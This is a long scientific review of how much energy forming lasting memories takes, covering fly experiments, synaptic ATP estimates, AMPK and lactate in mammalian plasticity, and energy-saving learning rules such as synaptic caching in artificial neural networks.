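Karbowski and Urban (2024), in *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines*, modelled up to about 10,000 neighbouring spines that influence one another, with rates of change based on cultured rat neurons. Energy use again peaked during the stimulation and quickly fell back. They calculated that storing one bit takes roughly 0.04 to 20 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), which is 10 million to 4.6 billion times kT, the typical energy of random molecular motion. The energy per bit rises with the number of spines and is lowest when only a small fraction of them receive the stimulation.

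Even the top of that range is about 500 million times smaller than 10 mJ per bit, but the two figures use different kinds of bit. Karbowski and Urban measure how far the states of the spines still differ from their usual pattern when the memory has faded to the level of noise, while Girard and colleagues count the information a fly needs to avoid an odour. Karbowski and Urban's model, like the earlier one, leaves out protein synthesis.

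Two other studies examine synaptic energy, but neither gives a figure for how much a memory takes. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) treats the energy available to a synapse as a budget in arbitrary units, which cannot be converted to joules. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) proposes a way to estimate ATP use in simulated networks that counts the upkeep of memories as a separate part of the brain's housekeeping energy.

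### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

Girard and colleagues compared their estimate with Karbowski's and found the synaptic figure "3 orders of magnitude" too small, meaning a thousandfold. Their own numbers give a much larger gap. They start from 3 million ATP molecules per synapse per minute, assume that the synapse keeps this up for an hour, and assume that 1,000 synapses change:

3 million × 60 minutes = 180 million ATP molecules per synapse

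180 million × 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J per molecule = 9 pJ per synapse

9 pJ × 1,000 synapses = 9 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule)

100 mJ ÷ 9 nJ ≈ 11 million

The gap is therefore about seven orders of magnitude, and it is larger with Karbowski's preferred figures. The 3 million is his upper limit, which assumes that every protein in the spine becomes active at one site, and it is three to ten times his estimate for a strengthening synapse.

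More generous assumptions do not close the gap. Karbowski's absolute maximum, with every protein active at all five of its sites, is 15 million ATP molecules a minute per synapse. If each of the fly's 4,000 or so mushroom body neurons had 1,000 synapses, and all of them ran at this maximum for a full day, they would use about 4 mJ.

| What the estimate counts | Energy (nJ) |
|---|---|
| Survival time lost after learning | 110,000,000 |
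| Extra sugar eaten after learning | 42,000,000 |
| Every mushroom body synapse at the maximum rate for a day | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 synapses for an hour, 3 million ATP a minute each | 9 |
| 1,000 synapses for an hour, Karbowski's range for strengthening | 1–3 |

Karbowski's figures are for rat spines, and fly synapses are built differently. But that could explain the difference only if a fly synapse used millions of times more energy than a rat's.

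A survival test could easily miss the extra ATP use that Pavlowsky and colleagues found after massed training. An hour of a fly's life corresponds to about 25 mJ, so a test that can only detect differences of about an hour would miss even energy use a million times larger than the synaptic estimate.

### What might account for the gap

LTM needs protein synthesis and ARM does not, but joining amino acids into new protein in a few thousand neurons would use far less than 100 mJ. If a fly captures 43% of that energy as ATP, it could join about 2 × 10¹⁷ amino acids, which would weigh some 40 micrograms, or about 4% of the body of a one-milligram fly. Making new protein also involves copying genes and transporting material, which take further energy.

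Girard and colleagues suggest that the energy might go to coordinated brain activity, such as the replay of recent experience, which helps consolidate memories in mammals and possibly in flies. Signalling uses more energy than changing synapses. If a fly's brain uses the same share of the body's resting energy as a human's, about 20%, it uses around 5 mJ an hour. The flies that had formed LTM lived about 17 hours, so for brain activity to account for the energy, their brains would have had to more than double their energy use until they died. Such a large increase is unlikely, because Plaçais and colleagues found higher fuel use in the mushroom bodies but not in the two other brain regions they examined.

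The energy could also go to the rest of the body. Fiorino and colleagues found that a fly produces about 50% more heat when active than when resting, or about 12 mJ more an hour, so trained flies would have to be active for about eight hours longer than controls to use up 100 mJ. Plaçais and colleagues found no difference in movement during the first four hours, but their flies had food, and flies without it may behave differently later on. A lasting rise in resting metabolic rate would have a similar effect without extra movement. Girard and colleagues accept that the control flies may not fully correct for such changes.

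The remaining possibility is that the flies never used most of the estimated energy. The survival estimate does not measure energy use if the flies died of thirst, and neither does the feeding estimate if flies eat more in order to trigger a signal. Both estimates could be far too high for unrelated reasons, with their rough agreement a coincidence. This would explain the gap more easily than protein or replay, neither of which can account for more than a small part of 100 mJ on any reasonable assumptions.

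### Varying the number of associations

Girard and colleagues propose measuring energy use while varying how many synapses change or how many things the animal learns. If learning two associations takes twice as much energy as learning one, synaptic changes probably use most of the energy. If it takes about the same amount, the energy more likely goes to something that happens once, such as a general change in the state of the brain or body.

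The result would also show whether each memory could plausibly take 100 mJ. A fly uses about 600 mJ in a day, so forming six memories would take as much energy as everything else it does that day.

A fair experiment would give every fly the same odours and shocks over the same hours, but pair shocks with two odours in one group, one odour in a second, and none in a third. Otherwise, the flies that learned more would also have received more shocks.

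The test has a weakness because tagged synapses share a neuron's new proteins, so two associations learned close together might need only one round of protein synthesis. The pair would then take less than twice the energy of one association, even if synaptic changes used all of it. Teaching the second association a day after the first should remove most of the overlap, and comparing the two schedules would show how much the associations share.

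Measuring energy use directly would be better than inferring it from survival or appetite, and Girard and colleagues suggest measuring heat during learning. The apparatus of Fiorino and colleagues can detect changes of about 0.1 µW in a single fly. An extra 100 mJ spread over four hours would double a fly's normal output of 7 µW, and even over a whole day it would add more than 1 µW. Their cameras would also show whether any increase came from extra movement. If trained flies with access to water gave off no more heat than controls, the 100 mJ could not be energy used to form the memory.

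## Energy and lasting memory in mammals

The fly experiments connect food, memory and survival in the same animal. In mammals, researchers have mostly studied these connections separately, often in brain slices. The closest parallel to the starving fly's switch is an enzyme that, when energy is low, lets a synapse strengthen but stops the change from lasting.

### An energy sensor that blocks late LTP

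The enzyme is AMPK (AMP-activated protein kinase), which also helps the glia of starving flies supply neurons with ketone bodies. AMP is an ATP molecule that has lost two of its three phosphate groups. It builds up when a cell uses ATP faster than it can rebuild it, and together with other enzymes it switches AMPK on. AMPK then makes the cell produce more ATP and use less, partly by slowing protein synthesis through inhibiting mTOR, a group of proteins that activates the cell's protein-building machinery.

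Since only late LTP needs new protein, a neuron with highly active AMPK should still form early LTP. Potter, O'Riordan and colleagues (2010) tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus in *Metabolic Regulation of Neuronal Plasticity by the Energy Sensor AMPK*. They added 2DG, a molecule that resembles glucose and interferes with its breakdown. ATP fell by half, and activated AMPK rose two- to threefold. They then stimulated the slices strongly enough to produce late LTP.

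At first, synapses in the slices treated with 2DG strengthened as much as those in untreated slices. After an hour the treated slices began to lose this gain, and by three hours they kept only 10% as much of it as untreated slices, or 30% after a different pattern of pulses. Ordinary transmission between the neurons was normal, so 2DG had not simply made the slices unhealthy.

The neurons might have lacked the energy for late LTP, or AMPK might have blocked it. To find out, Potter and colleagues added drugs that inhibit AMPK while 2DG was still present, and late LTP returned. ATP was presumably still low, although the group reports no measurement of it with 2DG and an AMPK inhibitor together, so the neurons seem to have had enough energy all along. Similarly, starving flies formed LTM once experimenters activated their dopamine neurons.

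Metformin, a diabetes drug that activates AMPK, blocked late LTP when it was present only during the stimulation. It had no effect if the researchers washed it out just beforehand or added it five minutes afterwards. The timing differs in flies, where a meal after training can still determine whether a lasting memory forms.

Inhibiting AMPK in slices with normal ATP also made LTP stronger than usual, which suggests that AMPK limits lasting change even when energy is plentiful. Other experiments gave conflicting results. *Isoform-specific effects of neuronal repression of the AMPK catalytic subunit* reports that suppressing either of two forms of AMPK in the neurons of aged mice left late LTP the same as in controls. The remaining form may have compensated, and the slices were not short of energy, so this doesn't directly contradict the 2DG result. *Butyric Acid Precursor Tributyrin Modulates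 Hippocampal Synaptic Plasticity* is harder to reconcile with it. In that study, a compound turned early LTP into late LTP, and one of the AMPK inhibitors that Potter and colleagues had used prevented this. That would mean AMPK helps late LTP form, but the inhibitor may also affect other enzymes, a general weakness of experiments that rely on inhibitors.

Some evidence comes from living animals. Potter and colleagues cite work by Dash's group, who injected an AMPK activator into the hippocampus of rats and found poorer long-term memory. Injecting glucose into the hippocampus improved the rats' memory of a location and lowered AMPK activity.

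Food shortage can also activate AMPK in a mammal's cortex. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, fed male mice so little that they lost 15% of their weight over two to three weeks. Activated AMPK in their visual cortex was 2.9 times the level in well-fed males. In females that had lost as much weight, it was 1.4 times the normal level, which was not a statistically significant difference. These measurements don't show whether a rise of this size in the hippocampus would stop a hungry male mouse from forming lasting memories.

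### Which fuel supports which kind of plasticity

Mammalian neurons, like those of flies, can use fuel from glia. Glial cells called astrocytes store glucose as glycogen and can turn the glycogen into lactate, which neurons take up and convert to pyruvate. Researchers have argued for decades about whether active neurons depend mainly on this lactate or on glucose they break down themselves.

Dembitskaya, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Lactate supply overtakes glucose when neural computational and cognitive loads scale up*, found that whether LTP requires lactate depends on how hard the neuron is working. They produced LTP in rat hippocampal neurons in two ways. The heavy protocol used 200 stimulations in rapid bursts. The light one paired 50 single pulses from the sending neuron with 50 from the receiving neuron, one pair every two seconds. When the researchers gave the recorded neuron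 oxamate, a drug that stops it from converting lactate, the heavy protocol no longer produced LTP, but the light one still did.

Small changes in the stimulation determined whether a neuron needed lactate to form LTP. When the receiving neuron fired twice per pairing instead of once, LTP required lactate after 50 pairings a second apart but not after 25. Neurons could also form LTP under the light protocol without breaking down glucose, by using lactate. When the researchers blocked both glucose breakdown and lactate use in a related protocol, the neurons formed no LTP.

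The group found a similar pattern in behaviour. They infused oxamate or salt water into the hippocampus of rats 45 minutes before the rats explored objects. In the easier task, the rats explored two objects, and the experimenters replaced one the next day. Both groups spent more time with the new object. In the harder task, the rats explored four objects, and the experimenters then swapped the positions of two. The control rats explored the swapped objects more, while the rats given oxamate treated all four alike. Two hours after training on the harder task, synapses in the hippocampus had strengthened in the control rats but not in those given oxamate.

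This division does not correspond to the one between early and late LTP. Dembitskaya and colleagues measured the synapses in their slices 50 to 60 minutes after stimulation, about when Potter's treated slices were just starting to lose their gains. The experiments therefore show that demanding activity needs an extra source of fuel, but not whether a change that lasts for days needs more fuel than one that lasts for hours.

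It is also unclear whether lactate acts as fuel here. Converting it gives a neuron both pyruvate and NADH, but supplying pyruvate did not restore LTP, while supplying NADH did. In Dembitskaya and colleagues' mathematical model, LTP is lost when ATP falls below a threshold. The model predicted new results well, but the group did not measure ATP in the neurons and accepts that a related molecule may be responsible.

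The review *Lactate dynamics in Parkinson's disease* summarises work by Descalzi's group in which blocking the breakdown of glycogen, or the transport of lactate from astrocytes, impaired animals' memory. Pyruvate or a ketone body restored it, but glucose with the same number of calories did not. Lactate entering neurons also supported the protein synthesis that learning triggers. This looks much like the fly, whose neurons need pyruvate, partly from glia, to form LTM. The recovery with pyruvate conflicts with its failure in Dembitskaya's slices, though the two experiments blocked different steps.

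Lactate can't simply replace glucose. Hollnagel, Cesetti and colleagues (2020) found that when hippocampal networks had lactate as their only fuel, transmission between neurons weakened and some fast rhythms broke down (*Lactate Attenuates Synaptic Transmission and Affects Brain Rhythms Featuring High Energy Expenditure*). A neuron may need lactate for heavy work but still function poorly on lactate alone.

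### Hungry mice see less precisely

The best evidence that a mammal's brain saves energy when food is short concerns vision. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of male mice until they fell to 85% of their normal weight. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so the results reflect weeks of restriction rather than immediate hunger.

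In the visual cortex of these mice, the currents that excite each neuron were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice because each receptor channel let less charge through. Neurons use one ATP to pump out every three sodium ions that enter with these currents, so the calculated ATP use also fell by 29%. Measurements with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cells were using ATP more slowly.

Neurons in the visual cortex of the food-restricted mice still fired as often as before. Their membranes had changed so that a given current altered the voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6–7 millivolts closer to the voltage at which they fire. But these changes also allowed small random fluctuations to make them fire. Each of these neurons typically responds best to edges at one angle, and in the food-restricted mice the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% wider. The mice also became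 worse at fine visual discrimination. Their levels of leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, had fallen as they lost fat, and giving them leptin restored the precision of their neurons.

In the 2024 study, female mice saved less energy than males (12% against 24%). The females' saving was not statistically significant, and their leptin had not clearly fallen. The results do not rule out a small effect in females, but it is too broad to say that mammals save energy in the cortex when hungry. Much of the other rodent work described here also used only males.

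These results show that a mammal's brain, like a fly's, adjusts its energy use to the food supply. But the mouse's brain saves energy on signalling. A mouse that sees less precisely may store a poorer memory of what it saw, while the process that makes memories last continues. The mice were also far from starving to death, unlike the flies. Laboratories routinely restrict food to motivate mice to perform tasks, which would make little sense if losing that much weight stopped them from learning.

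### What precision costs a synapse

Synapses are unreliable, and making them more reliable probably takes energy. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, a preprint from February 2026, models this. A synapse has *n* sites that can each release a packet of transmitter, with probability *p*, when a pulse arrives. If each packet produces a response of size *q*, the average response is *npq* and its variance is *np*(1 − *p*)*q*². The synapse can become more reliable while keeping the same average if it uses smaller packets and either more sites or a higher probability. With more sites it needs energy to maintain more packets, and with a higher probability it needs energy to pump out more calcium.

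The researchers applied the model to five published datasets in which experimenters had measured the same synapses before and after a change in strength. Most synapses were close to the minimum energy the model allows for their strength and reliability. With the costs that fitted best, the precision of a synapse (one divided by the variance) rises with the fifth power of its energy budget. Cutting the budget by 10% would therefore make the variance about 1.7 times as large (1 ÷ 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.7).

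When a synapse changed in strength, its inferred energy budget changed by an amount that depended on the relative size of the change. From this the researchers could predict how variable the synapse would be afterwards. This was a real test because they had not used that variability to make the prediction. But they inferred the energy from the responses rather than measuring it, so the "budget" could stand for anything that limits precision in the same way, such as the space available for packets.

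The budget also covers the energy a synapse uses to transmit signals once its strength has changed, which suggests that learning can alter how much energy the synapse uses. It leaves out the energy needed to make the change, such as the energy for phosphorylation and protein synthesis in Karbowski's estimates.

### A task takes less fuel once the animal has learned it

The energy neurons use to perform a task can also fall with learning. In the July 2026 preprint *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues measured glucose inside neurons while mice learned. They used a protein that glows according to the glucose level around it and recorded its light through an optical fibre in the brain. The signal drops when neurons use glucose faster than they take it in. In most experiments, they also recorded calcium to track the neurons' activity.

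They first checked the method in the visual cortex. Moving stripes lowered the glucose in neurons there, and drugs that silenced the neurons prevented the drop. A version of the protein that could not detect glucose showed no drop.

In the first learning task, thirsty male mice had to find water in a maze. They took over a minute on the first run and less than 20 seconds within a few runs. Glucose in hippocampal neurons fell much less on later runs than on the first, even after the researchers adjusted for the shorter runs. The neurons were also less active on later runs. Learning made no difference in a part of the hypothalamus that regulates the body's glucose.

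A smaller drop in the neurons' glucose could mean they were using less or taking in more. Once the mice knew the maze, the researchers blocked the proteins that carry glucose into cells. If the neurons had still been using a lot, their glucose should then have fallen. It did not, which suggests they were using less.

Xue and colleagues then let seven mice run the same maze 15 times and blocked the shortest route before the sixteenth run. The time to reach the water rose from about 10 seconds to over a minute, and the drop in glucose grew again, starting when the mice met the obstacle. The one mouse whose path the researchers show in detail used little glucose in the corridor on its way to the obstacle and much more on its way back through the same corridor.

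In a third task, which took days to learn, mice reached through a slit to grasp a pellet of water gel. Their success rate rose from 20% to 50% over seven sessions. The researchers compared only successful reaches, so the movement was similar each time. Neurons in the motor cortex used less glucose per successful reach as the sessions went on. The overall calcium signal did not change significantly in this task or after the change of route.

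| Situation | Region | Glucose use by neurons | Overall activity (calcium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a maze | Hippocampus | Fell | Fell |
| Finding the usual route blocked | Hippocampus | Rose | No significant change |
| Learning to reach for a pellet | Motor cortex | Fell | No significant change |

The calcium signal combines activity from many cells, so learning could change which neurons fire without changing the total. Xue and colleagues suggest that a learned task may need fewer active synapses. Some of the extra glucose during new learning might also go to changing synapses.

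### What the drugs show

The researchers tested two drugs in the reaching task. AP5 blocks NMDA receptors, which let calcium into a neuron when it and the sending neuron are active together. Many forms of LTP need these receptors. Mice given AP5 during training did not learn, and their motor cortex never showed the high glucose use of the first session. Anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, delayed learning when given after each of the first three sessions. Glucose use in these mice started high and stayed high.

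Xue and colleagues infer that changes dependent on NMDA receptors first use extra energy, and that protein synthesis then remodels the circuit so that it does the task with less energy. The anisomycin result fits this, but mice that have not learned the task are still beginners, and beginners use more glucose anyway. The AP5 result is also ambiguous because the drug abolished the glucose drop even when mice only looked at moving stripes, so in the reaching task it may have suppressed ordinary signalling as well as plasticity. Each drug group had only three or four mice.

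### How a memory could repay the energy it took

These experiments measure the energy used to do a task before and after learning it. The recordings cover only the run through the maze or the few seconds around a reach, while protein synthesis and consolidation continue for hours afterwards. The energy used in the first run probably includes some for early synaptic change, but it also includes energy for exploring, making mistakes and paying attention. The drop in energy use during the task therefore doesn't show whether storing the memory takes a lot of energy or a little.

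If forming a memory takes an amount of energy *C* and each later use of it saves *s*, then after *C*/*s* uses the memory has saved as much energy as it took to form. Neither quantity is known here because the sensor measures changes in brightness, not joules. It also detects only glucose. If practised neurons relied more on lactate, they would use less glucose without saving as much energy as the signal suggests.

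A mouse that has learned a route may save more energy in its muscles than in its brain, because it walks for 20 seconds instead of a minute. The mouse results are compatible with one possible reason why flies stop forming lasting memories when food is short. A lasting memory can save more energy over a lifetime than it took to form, but a starving animal may die before it has used the memory often enough to recover that energy.

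### Does glucose help people remember?

If low energy blocks lasting memory, extra glucose might improve it. Potter and colleagues cite experiments in which rats given glucose immediately after being trained to avoid danger remembered the training better the next day. Glucose injected an hour later did not help. This timing roughly matches the short period in which AMPK can block late LTP.

Psychologists have tested the same idea in people by giving some a glucose drink and others a sugar-free sweetened drink. Better recall after the glucose would not show that memory had been short of fuel. Glucose also makes the body release insulin, which affects the brain directly, and a drink taken before the lesson could improve attention without affecting storage. Giving the drink just after the lesson, as with the rats, would rule out an effect on attention during the lesson but not an effect of insulin.

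The amount of glucose in a brain doesn't show how much fuel the brain is using. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment*, explain that a high level can mean faster supply or slower use. Brain scans that track a labelled form of glucose mainly show how much of it cells take up and trap, not whether the cells burn it. Li and colleagues also report that the brain's ATP level stays fairly steady while the rate at which it makes ATP changes a great deal. If so, a healthy person who has eaten normally probably isn't short of ATP while learning, and a benefit from extra glucose would need another explanation.

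The human evidence that Li and colleagues describe bears more directly on energy use, but not on lasting memory. In one small study, healthy adults received an infusion of fat that made them temporarily resistant to insulin. This changed the ratio of two energy-carrying molecules in the hippocampus during sustained mental work, but Li and colleagues caution that such a ratio does not show that neurons lacked ATP. In people with diabetes, blood sugar explains only a limited part of the differences in cognitive performance, and damage to blood vessels and other effects of the disease complicate any comparison with healthy people.

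### How far the fly result carries over

Part of the mechanism found in flies may also apply to mammals, because in both flies and mice a low energy supply can block the form of lasting change that needs new protein while leaving a shorter-lived form intact. The mouse evidence comes mostly from brain slices, and the role of AMPK is still disputed. The energy needed to form a lasting memory almost certainly does not scale in proportion to an animal's daily energy use. One such memory takes a fly an estimated 100 mJ, a large share of its daily energy, yet people form many lasting memories in a day. A human brain running on 20 watts uses 100 mJ in five milliseconds.

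In the mammal experiments described here, no one made a hungry animal store a lasting memory and then measured what it lost by doing so, as Plaçais and Preat did with flies. In principle, experimenters could do this by training food-restricted mice while inhibiting AMPK in the hippocampus, or by using mice with less Letm1, whose memories seemed to last longer. Control mice would need to get the same drug or genetic change but have nothing to learn.

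Survival would be a poor outcome to measure, since laboratories normally end food or water restriction long before an animal dies. Xue and colleagues, for example, stopped restricting water if a mouse fell below 80% of its starting weight. Researchers would have to measure weight loss instead, or the food a mouse needs to hold its weight, and the energy used to form one memory might be too small to affect either. Training the mice on many different lessons over several weeks would give a better chance of detecting an effect.

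## Learning rules that spend less energy

Animal experiments measure the energy used to learn one or two things, but a brain stores many more. With artificial neural networks, researchers can add up every change to every synapse and estimate how the energy grows with the amount stored. Li and van Rossum did this in 2020, and their reviewers knew of no earlier work on energy efficiency in learning.

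An artificial neuron has a number for each of its synapses, called a weight, which stands for the synapse's strength. Learning consists of changing the weights. Li and van Rossum assume that each change takes energy in proportion to its size, whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. The energy used in learning, in arbitrary units, is then the sum of the sizes of all the changes:

*M* = Σ |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(*t* − 1)|

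Here *w*ᵢ(*t*) is the weight of synapse *i* at time step *t*, and the sum covers every synapse and every step. Li and van Rossum had no measurements to base this formula on, so they also tried other versions. Their results hardly changed when energy rose less steeply or somewhat more steeply with the size of a weight change, or when only strengthening a synapse used energy.

### Why a perceptron uses so much energy

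The first simulations used a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two groups. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold and no otherwise. Each pattern was a list of 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the right answer was random too. The weights changed only when the perceptron made a mistake, and then every weight moved by one fixed step in the direction that would have helped. The perceptron went through the patterns repeatedly until it classified them all correctly.

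A correction for one pattern often undoes part of an earlier correction for another, and both use energy. Each weight therefore goes up and down almost at random. After *K* corrections it has moved *K* steps, but a random walk ends on average only about 0.8√*K* steps from where it began. Li and van Rossum compare the energy used with the minimum needed to move each weight straight from its starting value to its final one.

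The waste grows with the number of patterns. A perceptron with *N* synapses can learn at most about 2*N* random patterns, and as the number of patterns *P* approaches that limit, fewer and fewer sets of weights classify them all correctly. The number of corrections is about 2*P*/(2 − *P*/*N*)², which leads to this ratio:

*M* (perceptron) / *M* (minimum) = √(π*P*) / (2 − *P*/*N*)

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, the perceptron uses about 56 times the minimum energy. With 1,900 patterns, the formula gives about 770 times the minimum, and Li and van Rossum report about 900. Their figure is higher mostly because the simulated weights end up somewhat closer to their starting values than they would after a true random walk.

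No learning rule could reach the minimum unless the final weights were known in advance. The minimum is also calculated only for the weights that the perceptron found, and another correct set might be closer to the starting weights. The comparison still matters for brains. Li and van Rossum cite evidence that neurons in the cerebellum and cortex operate close to their maximum capacity, where learning wastes the most energy.

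### Synaptic caching

Li and van Rossum's remedy, synaptic caching, keeps changes in a cheap, temporary form and makes them permanent only occasionally. The model for the cheap form is ARM in flies and early LTP in mammals. Each weight is the sum of a transient component, which can fade, and a lasting component. Learning then works as follows:

1. When the perceptron makes a mistake, add the correction to the transient component of each weight.
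2. Let the transient components decay towards zero as time passes.
3. If the transient component of any synapse grows beyond a set size, the consolidation threshold, consolidate all the neuron's synapses. Add each transient component to the lasting one and reset the transient one to zero.
4. When learning ends, consolidate whatever is left.

Consolidation takes energy equal to the size of the change in the lasting component. Keeping a transient component takes energy at every time step, equal to its size times a constant, *c*. Nobody knows the value of *c* for a real synapse.

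Suppose five corrections to one synapse are +0.3, −0.2, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.3, and that the transient component does not decay.

| Correction | Energy so far if each change is stored at once | Transient component with caching |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Storing each change immediately takes 1.5 units of energy. With caching, the synapse consolidates a single change of 0.5 at the end. The values in the last column add up to 1.6, so maintenance takes 1.6*c* and the total is 0.5 + 1.6*c*. Caching uses less energy when *c* is below 0.625.

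A perceptron needs a much smaller *c*, because the transient components use energy during every pattern, including those it classifies correctly. Li and van Rossum's formulas imply that a perceptron learning 1,000 patterns with 1,000 synapses makes about 2,000 mistakes over about 32,000 presentations. With the best threshold and no decay, the energy is about √(2π(1 + *cT*)/3) times the minimum, where *T* is the number of presentations. The first row of this table gives the exact result for storage that takes no energy, when the best policy is to consolidate once at the end.

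| Maintenance cost *c* | Energy as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 26 |
| 0.05 or more | 56, the same as without caching |

The threshold balances the energy used for consolidation against the energy used to maintain transient components. If it is low, the neuron consolidates often and loses most of the energy savings. If it is high, the neuron maintains large transient components for a long time.

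Decay makes a high threshold riskier. If the transient component in the five-step example lost a fifth of its value between corrections, it would end at 0.34 instead of 0.5. The network would lose about a third of what it had learned and need more lessons to replace it. When decay is fast, the best policy is therefore to consolidate often, and caching saves little energy.

At moderate rates of decay, the best threshold depends on *c*. If maintenance takes little energy, a high threshold saves the most, though learning takes longer. If maintenance takes a lot, a lower threshold is better because learning finishes sooner. Under some settings, a perceptron with decay learned faster than one without it, but Li and van Rossum did not find this in networks with several layers.

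In simulations, caching cut the energy used by as much as tenfold. It saved 80% in a network of spiking neurons, which send pulses as real neurons do, but in that simulation transient changes neither decayed nor needed maintenance. Both figures are closer to a best case than to an estimate of what a brain would save.

Li and van Rossum also trained a network with a layer of 100 neurons between its inputs and outputs to recognise handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, the standard method for such networks, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts all of them slightly to reduce it. Without caching, the network used at least 20 times the minimum energy. With caching, it used anywhere from close to the minimum to as much as it did without caching, again depending on decay and maintenance. The energy needed rose roughly exponentially with accuracy until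 accuracy levelled off.

### How caching compares with real synapses

Caching resembles synaptic tagging and capture, in which all of a neuron's tagged synapses can use the proteins the neuron makes after strong stimulation. In Li and van Rossum's model, a neuron likewise consolidates all its synapses when one passes the threshold. They suggest that this arrangement serves to save energy, which would also explain why reward, novelty and punishment affect consolidation, since these mark events worth remembering.

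Their model also predicts that enough transient change should trigger consolidation by itself. The fly evidence doesn't fit this well, because massed training leaves a good deal of ARM but no LTM. A simple threshold on accumulated change would not distinguish massed from spaced training unless the rests between sessions add to the transient change. The rests could instead switch on consolidation another way, such as through the slow waves in the dopamine neurons. Saving energy would then not depend on a threshold inside the synapse.

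### The reviewers' objection to the cost model

The reviewers thought it strange that Li and van Rossum counted only the energy for changing weights in the ordinary perceptron, but also counted the energy for maintaining them in the version with caching. They asked whether caching would still help if lasting changes needed maintenance and transient ones took energy to make.

Li and van Rossum replied that caching saves less if making a transient change takes energy. In the five-step example, suppose a transient change takes half as much energy as a lasting one of the same size. The five corrections then add 0.75 to the energy used, and caching saves energy only while *c* is below about 0.16. But if lasting changes need maintenance during learning, putting off consolidation saves more.

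The answer holds for the learning period, but a memory may last for years afterwards. During that time, networks trained with and without caching would use the same energy to maintain the same weights, so the difference in the energy they used for learning would matter less. This could be important because, in Karbowski's model, a new memory usually adds only a small fraction to the energy needed to keep earlier ones.

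### Counting changes or adding up their sizes

The energy a change takes may not depend on its size. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (van Rossum and Pache, 2024) defines M1 as the sum of the sizes of all changes and M0 as the number of changes. M1 is the natural measure if most of the energy goes into building protein, since a larger change needs more protein. M0 fits better if each change takes the same energy whatever its size, as it might if setting a molecular tag uses most of the energy. In the five-step example, storing each change at once gives an M0 of 5 and an M1 of 1.5. Consolidating once gives an M0 of 1 and an M1 of 0.5, leaving aside maintenance.

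The way of learning that gives the lowest M0 may not give the lowest M1. Small steps keep M1 low because the weights overshoot less, but learning then takes more of them, which raises M0. M0 is lowest at the intermediate step size where the network learns fastest.

Van Rossum and Pache used backpropagation to train a network to classify images of handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), one hidden layer and ten outputs (one for each digit). They trained it on one image at a time until it classified 95% of a separate set of images correctly. This took at least 100 million changes to synapses, or roughly 1,300 per synapse in a network with 100 hidden neurons and 79,400 synapses.

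Backpropagation changes every synapse for every image, so larger networks use more energy even when the task is no harder. A network with ten times as many hidden neurons needs only about 44% fewer images. M0 therefore rises as the number of hidden neurons to the power 0.75, or about 5.6 times for every tenfold increase. M1 rises more slowly, as the number of hidden neurons to the power 0.43, or about 2.7 times for every tenfold increase, because each change is smaller in a larger network.

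Brains have far more synapses than any one task needs. Van Rossum and Pache extrapolated these trends to the macaque primary visual cortex, which has about 300 billion synapses. If backpropagation changed all of them, it would make about 100,000 times more changes than necessary, and M1 would be about 700 times larger. The exact factors mean little because they are extrapolated from thousands of neurons to about 150 million, but the general point doesn't depend on them.

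### Confining change to connected paths

Van Rossum and Pache first tried to save energy in a large network by changing only a random set of synapses, chosen anew for each image. This saved no energy because learning slowed down. If a tenth of the synapses change each time, the network probably improves about a tenth as much, so it needs about ten times as many images and makes about as many changes in total.

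Keeping the same random set throughout training did save energy. The network then behaves like a smaller one, because most of its synapses never change. Van Rossum and Pache had found that the network needs about 100 hidden neurons to learn the task when all synapses can change. They inferred that, for learning to succeed, each input must connect to each output by about 100 routes on which both synapses can change.

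In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, it is best to let 10% of the 784,000 synapses from the inputs change, along with every synapse leading to the outputs, since there are only 10,000 of those. In total, 88,400 of the 794,000 synapses can then change. In much larger networks, however, random selection often includes a synapse into a hidden neuron but not the one that leads out of it. Changing the first then does little good, and energy use rises again with network size.

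Choosing hidden neurons instead of single synapses, and letting all the synapses into and out of each chosen neuron change, solves this problem. Learning then takes place in a small network inside a large fixed one, so the energy used does not depend on the size of the large network. M0 was lowest with about 60 chosen neurons and M1 with about 100. Based on the trends above, this method should reduce M0 about 30-fold and M1 about sevenfold in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons.

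A network restricted in this way no longer learns faster as it gets larger. It may also reach a lower final accuracy, as a network with 100 hidden neurons did when van Rossum and Pache trained it for much longer under a fixed restriction.

### Changing only the synapses with large updates

The other remedy lets any synapse change, but only when the change would be large. For each image, the network calculates all the changes that backpropagation would make and makes only the largest ones among the synapses from the inputs to the hidden neurons. One version selects the largest changes separately for each hidden neuron, and the other selects them across the whole layer.

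In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, this greatly reduced M0 while changing only about 1% of those synapses for each image. The changes still spread across many synapses over the course of training, so, unlike a fixed restriction, the method barely lowered the best accuracy the network could reach.

M1 fell much less than M0. A weight that must rise by 0.5 adds the same amount to M1 whether it rises in five steps of 0.1 or one step of 0.5, although M0 falls from five to one. Skipping small changes lowers M1 only when it prevents a weight from moving one way and then back.

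Combining both remedies, by making the largest changes only on connected paths, worked best, and energy use was again independent of network size. Adding caching saved more energy. With the best threshold, it reduced M0 so much that large networks no longer needed the other methods, but to keep M1 low they still needed changes confined to connected paths. Restricting only consolidation, while letting transient changes spread through the whole network, did not help.

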